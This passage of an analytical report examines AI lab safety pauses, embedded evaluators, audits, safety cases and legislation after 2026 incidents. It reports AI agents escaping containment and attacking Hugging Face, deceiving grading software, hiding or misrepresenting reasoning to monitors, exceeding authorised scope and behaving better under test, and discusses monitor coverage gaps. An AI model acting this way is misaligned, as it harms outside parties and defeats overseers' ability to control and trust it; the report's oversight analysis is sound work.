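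OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework. The company says the work came at "great cost" and delayed its research, but it has published no figure. It would have incurred some of that cost anyway, because Astra would have needed stronger containment even if the July test had gone perfectly.

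Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios points out that Anthropic had earlier argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. That view is hard to hold after an incident in a test that the rules allowed.

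OpenAI had to stop again on 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time OpenAI paused training of all its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out. Some attempts succeeded because of flaws in software and in OpenAI's settings that remained after a month of security work in August. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents found, and says no route to the internet was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool used across the web, so the pause also helped people outside the company.

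In October, METR and Redwood Research also reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The July break-in was the worst known case of a wider problem, and OpenAI found much of the rest only by reviewing earlier activity.

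In the last stop, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report (September 2026) citing the Wall Street Journal.

### Which stops followed a rule

| What stopped | For how long | What prompted it | Did an earlier rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra | Partly, for Astra |
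| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same two events | Partly, if the run fell under the Critical rule |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Break-ins during its own tests | No published rule known |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet | Perhaps for the affected run, but not for the rest |
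| OpenAI's public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release shelved | Results of internal tests | A review was required, but the pass mark is not public |

Most of the training pauses came after an agent had escaped. The restrictions on Astra are the clearest exception. OpenAI had written down the Critical level more than a year earlier and acted on it in August. But it did so less than three weeks after linking its agents to Hugging Face, so it is impossible to say how strictly it would have applied the rule in a summer without incidents.

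OpenAI's decision to hold back the finished GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that review can work, because it was based on tests and came before any reported harm to customers. The evidence would be more convincing if OpenAI published the standard that the model failed. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether a company that shelves a model and later releases it has improved the model or lowered the standard.

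Pausing after an incident has some value. Managers at both companies gave up weeks of work despite being in a race, which is more than many critics expected, and the September pause was broader than the fault that caused it. But a pause that depends on an incident comes too late for anyone harmed in it, and it also depends on the company noticing. In July, OpenAI didn't realise until a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended that its own agents were probably behind it.

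### The Axios report of 24 November

Some employees doubt that these changes are enough. In *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) writes that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer think their most powerful unreleased models can be safely released. The sources describe models that are difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some think the problem can be solved, but others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several fear that executives will put profits first.

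An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this costs it money. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work. Neither spokesperson, as quoted by Axios, denied that staff have these doubts.

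The sources are anonymous, so readers can't check how much each of them knows. Axios describes them as familiar with the internal debates, which could mean a researcher who tested the models or somebody who only heard about the tests. Some of the people it spoke to about training new models were outside the two companies. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to call a reporter. But employees have obvious reasons to hide their names when they criticise their employer, and although more than two dozen sources are too few to show what "many" of the staff think, that is a lot for a story of this kind.

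Public sources support parts of the story. OpenAI has reported that its agents escaped from tests in July and September. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment wrote under his own name that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

The most serious claim, which has less support, is that the newest models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. This claim comes from Axios' sources. In the July incident, however, OpenAI found that the agents wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the grading software. Both accounts could be true of different models. If the sources are right, monitoring a model's written reasoning will catch less than it would have in July. OpenAI also monitors its models' internal activity, which doesn't depend on what they write, but it has published little about how well this works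 on a model that hides its reasoning.

Axios reports a proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only limited products based on them. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were inside OpenAI, and most ran on a model the company never intended to release. According to Business Today, researchers warn that internal testing and use carry their own risks.

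## Independent checks for fast AI projects

A review just before public release would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the models that attacked it. For this reason, Apollo Research, which looks for signs that AI models are covertly working against their developers, wants outside testers to work inside AI companies. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that much of the risk depends on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitors cover every use of it, and that someone who sees only the finished model can't check these. Apollo was preparing to do this work itself, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the July attack fits its argument well.

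These embedded evaluators are one of four ways to check a fast AI project. Outside auditors could instead examine the company periodically. The company could refuse to continue a training run until it has a convincing safety case, or the law could require some or all of these checks.

| | Embedded evaluators | Outside audit | Safety case for training | Law and the White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
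| Who checks | Outside staff working on the company's premises | An outside firm or non-profit | Mostly the company's own staff | Auditors, state officials and courts |
| What they see | Internal tools and records, with exceptions | Whatever the contract allows | Potentially everything | Whatever the law lets them demand |
| When they can act | During training and internal use | At intervals and after big changes | Before a run continues | From 2028 for Illinois audits; courts mostly act after harm |
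| Can they stop work? | No | No | Yes, but the company decides | Not under the accord |
| Time it costs | Little delay if they work alongside staff | Under a week to over 20 working days per model | OpenAI reports slower releases but gives no figure | Unknown |
| Tried? | Since October 2026 | Only in weaker forms | At OpenAI | Companies signed the accord in September 2026 |

### Evaluators inside the company

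In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made embedded evaluators the first step of a plan to slow AI development. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have roughly an employee's access, check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman then said that OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

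Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six METR employees have desks, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

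METR had previously reviewed Anthropic's work from outside. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of a February 2026 risk report, METR staff read five passages left out of the public version, saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. That is a lot of access by the standards of the field, but reviewers who work by sending questions can miss problems they don't know to ask about, which someone working inside the company might come across by accident.

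Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological dangers, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers.

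The fourth organisation, Transluce, is a non-profit research laboratory that will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and any request for more access. Transluce also can't publish results about models available only inside OpenAI. This is a serious restriction, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. The full findings will still go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

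Critics also object to the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators have to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation with anyone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, they can say so.

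OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Trade secrets are a fair reason for some control, but staff may already have been nervous about talking to assessors. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, says that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, employees who have seen colleagues fired will probably hesitate to tell an evaluator about a problem.

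Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations and the programme itself, but thinks the programme falls well short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, though OpenAI admitted the evaluators voluntarily and the six-week pilot may lead to something better. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

None of these evaluators can stop a training run or a release, whereas NASA's Technical Authority can at least refuse a waiver. The evaluators can publish their findings, and Transluce can also complain to the board's committee. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings don't influence the company's decisions.

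### Outside audits and their levels of assurance

An audit differs from an embedded evaluation mainly because it has a defined question and a formal conclusion. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as rigorous outside verification of a company's safety and security claims, using deep access to non-public information. The auditors would also compare the company's practices with relevant standards and examine the whole organisation, including internal deployment and how managers make safety decisions.

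Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for rating how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and draw conclusions mostly about one system. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and assess risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any company deception that would affect the result. Nobody can yet do an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

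The levels are useful because "audited" can otherwise mean many different things. An auditor at AAL-1 who reads an accurate but incomplete set of documents could approve a dangerous company in good faith, much as the FAA approved the 737 MAX.

The type of access auditors have also affects what they can learn about a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels. With black-box access, testers can only ask the model questions and read its output. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets them examine everything and retrain the model for their tests.

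The difference between black-box and grey-box testing can be large for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. By the formula used earlier for rockets, a black-box tester needs almost 30,000 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. A grey-box tester who suspects that answer can calculate its probability directly, but only for the exact wordings they think to try.

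Testers need time as well as access. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some assessments last more than 20 working days, which lets testers write new tests, find mistakes in them and run them again. Delaying every model by a month would be expensive for a company that releases several a year, so Charnock and colleagues would reserve the deepest access for big jumps in ability and give testers much less for minor updates.

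Many of the people behind the auditing proposal work for organisations that would do the audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. They probably know best what auditors need, but they also stand to gain if there are more auditors. As a check on them, the proposal includes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could take away an auditor's accreditation.

### A safety case before training continues

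An evaluator's report arrives while the work continues. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a stricter arrangement, under which a training run would have to wait for a safety case showing that it can continue safely. This is the reverse of what happened in June.

One claim Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that monitors would detect a model's reasoning about how to undermine its controls. A safety case might claim, more specifically, that the monitors will catch at least 95 percent of attempts during the run. In an invented example, the staff could report as evidence that the monitors caught all 59 attempts that testers staged. By the same formula, that result is just enough to support the claim with 95 percent confidence.

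A reviewer would then look for gaps in the evidence. If the monitors cover only 80 percent of the run, and attempts are equally likely at any point in it, the demonstrated detection rate falls to 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 percent. The 59 staged attempts may also be very different from a real one, particularly if the model has learned to keep its plans out of its written reasoning. The reviewer could halt the run until the monitors cover all of it, and ask another team to stage new attempts without warning the people who run the monitors.

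That exchange is the main value of a safety case, because a number is much easier to challenge than a claim like "we monitor our training runs". However, OpenAI's staff write the case and OpenAI decides whether it is good enough, so it adds discipline more than independence. Transluce will have permission to read safety case documents, which is a start toward independent review. A safety case, like Lockheed's list of unmet standards, also leaves out any gap nobody has noticed.

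### The White House accord and state law

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, as did OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the four layers a company should have under the accord: controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees all of this.

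The accord has no legal force and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose an auditor it likes and agree on an easy set of questions. The accord did have some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its November programme supports its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI mentioned the accord but not Altman's earlier, more demanding pledge.

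State laws are more binding but slower to take effect. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which gives the auditing profession time to grow but lets companies set their own terms for more than a year. California's registry of auditors should make it easier to find out who does this work, but it doesn't show who does it well, and most of the standards for judging auditors don't exist yet.

Courts can act sooner, but usually after the damage is done. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI will have a chance to contest that claim.

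Amodei has asked for much stronger law. The Decoder reports that he wants qualified outsiders to test models for four kinds of danger, and a government agency that can block or withdraw a model, as the FAA can with an aircraft. His later essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would also require embedded evaluators and limit how fast AI can be used to improve itself. Combining embedded evaluators with an agency that can block a model makes sense, because METR's team at Anthropic may learn a great deal but can't stop anything, while the FAA had the power to stop the 737 MAX but didn't know enough about it.

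Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports these proposals but doubts that they would constrain companies much. A company could write a risk report that satisfies the law but gives readers very little information. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate policy for its real decisions. Giving the agency legal power to block models would help only if its staff could recognise an uninformative report.

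### Whether auditors are competent, independent and safe to let in

Some security professionals think the teams are far too small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

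If six people spent one minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files from the July incident and worked 40 hours a week, they would need almost five weeks to read them all. Evaluators therefore have to let AI do much of the reading, at the risk that it misleads them. But a small team can be useful without reading everything. It can pick one important claim, demand the evidence for it and check whether that evidence exists. Only three people carried out the six-day investigation at OpenAI, and it was useful.

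Financial independence is a harder problem. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Accenture does not meet that standard. Its engineers may do honest work, but an unfavourable report could cost Accenture much more than the evaluation fee.

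Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which helps keep it independent. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford to lose a client. However, the company still decides whether to let either of them in and whom to invite. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for the friendliest auditor, and a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company. They also want other ways of paying auditors. For example, all developers could pay into one fund, which would then assign the auditors.

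The companies worry that an evaluator who works for several of them could carry secrets from one to another. Anthropic therefore withholds its model architecture from METR, although it says it will generally try to share such details where the need is strong enough. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR has also isolated its team, so that even colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see the work. Outside evaluators are also a target for thieves. METR disclosed this year that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

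These drawbacks are real, but Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries handle them with temporary accounts, reading rooms on the company's premises and records of who opened which file. Secrets that are also evidence of danger are harder to handle. For example, a detail of how a company trains its models may be useful to a rival and also explain why a model cheats. If the company alone decides what counts as a trade secret, it can use that label to hide evidence of danger, so METR's right to dispute redactions in public matters a lot.

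A review could also help a company's rivals by slowing the company down. Embedded evaluators cause little delay because they work at the same time as the staff. Long audits and safety cases cause more. As in the earlier example of two companies that both skip a review, the solution is to require them of every competitor. This is the best argument for making reviews legally required rather than voluntary.

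### What a single secret project would keep

Some people propose dealing with the race by having a single project, perhaps run by a government, build the most powerful AI. Rival companies would then matter less, though rival countries would remain. Such a project would probably be secret, which would weaken most of the checks described so far, because they depend on outsiders who can publish.

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, published in 2022 but mostly written in 2017, describes what Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thinks an adequate project would need. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) He asks for trustworthy people in command, the ability to keep research closed, security good enough to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the code, and a real commitment to the good of everyone.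 At least one person with technical control must understand deeply how an AI could go wrong, and everyone else must expect the work to be difficult and dangerous. The project also needs enough resources to stay a year or more ahead of less careful rivals.

Yudkowsky has good reasons for each of his six requirements. If a careless group could copy the code, the careful group's precautions would achieve little, and a year's lead gives people time to stop and think. But two of the requirements exist to keep outsiders out, and the others mostly concern the quality of the people inside, so very little is left to catch a mistake that all of those people share. Commitment does not prevent such mistakes. Stockton Rush was committed enough to his submersible to dive in it himself, and he died when it imploded.

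A secret project can still have independent reviewers. The F-117 had few overseers, but they worked for the defence secretary, not Lockheed. A secret AI project could have a second team of cleared engineers who run their own tests, keep their own records and report to someone outside the project. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of an audit team, on site and under strict confidentiality, which would also work in a government laboratory.

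These reviewers would need more formal power than METR has at Anthropic. An evaluator who can publish findings can embarrass a company into fixing a fault, but reviewers in a secret project can't, so they need the power to refuse sign-off. The project's leaders would also have to accept that their own reviewers might delay them while a foreign rival kept going. Few leaders would set up such a system for themselves, so the legislature or head of government that pays for the project should probably insist on it at the start.

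### How far the comparison with aircraft holds

All of these proposals borrow from industries with much more experience. An aircraft inspector can compare a wing with a published standard that reflects decades of accidents. An AI evaluator often has to invent the test, run it and argue about what a good result would be. Evaluators also have few past failures to study, which makes it hard to estimate how likely a serious one is. These problems weaken any formal approval, because a reviewer who signs off a model against a poor standard may only make people overconfident.

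AI models also change far more often than aircraft. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Aircraft engineers would recognise this as change control, which they have had trouble with even at a much slower pace of change.

In other ways, software is easier to check than an aircraft. Every copy of a model's weights is identical, so one copy can't have an assembly fault, such as crossed wires, that the others lack. Engineers can save a model, run the same test on it thousands of times and go back to an earlier version if necessary. The 299 successful trials that would have been impractical for a Moon rocket might take an afternoon. But those trials are good evidence only if the test resembles real use. Some models can detect the difference and may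 behave better during a test, which a physical structure like the Titan's hull could not do.

The biggest difference between rocket and AI projects may be that distance can protect people from a failed rocket test. A rocket team can find some faults by letting tests fail, as long as it keeps people away from the test stand. Distance doesn't protect people from a model that can reach the internet, and engineers can't recall a model that someone has copied to computers elsewhere. An AI team can safely learn by failing only if its containment can hold the faults, so someone outside the team should check the containment before the tests begin.
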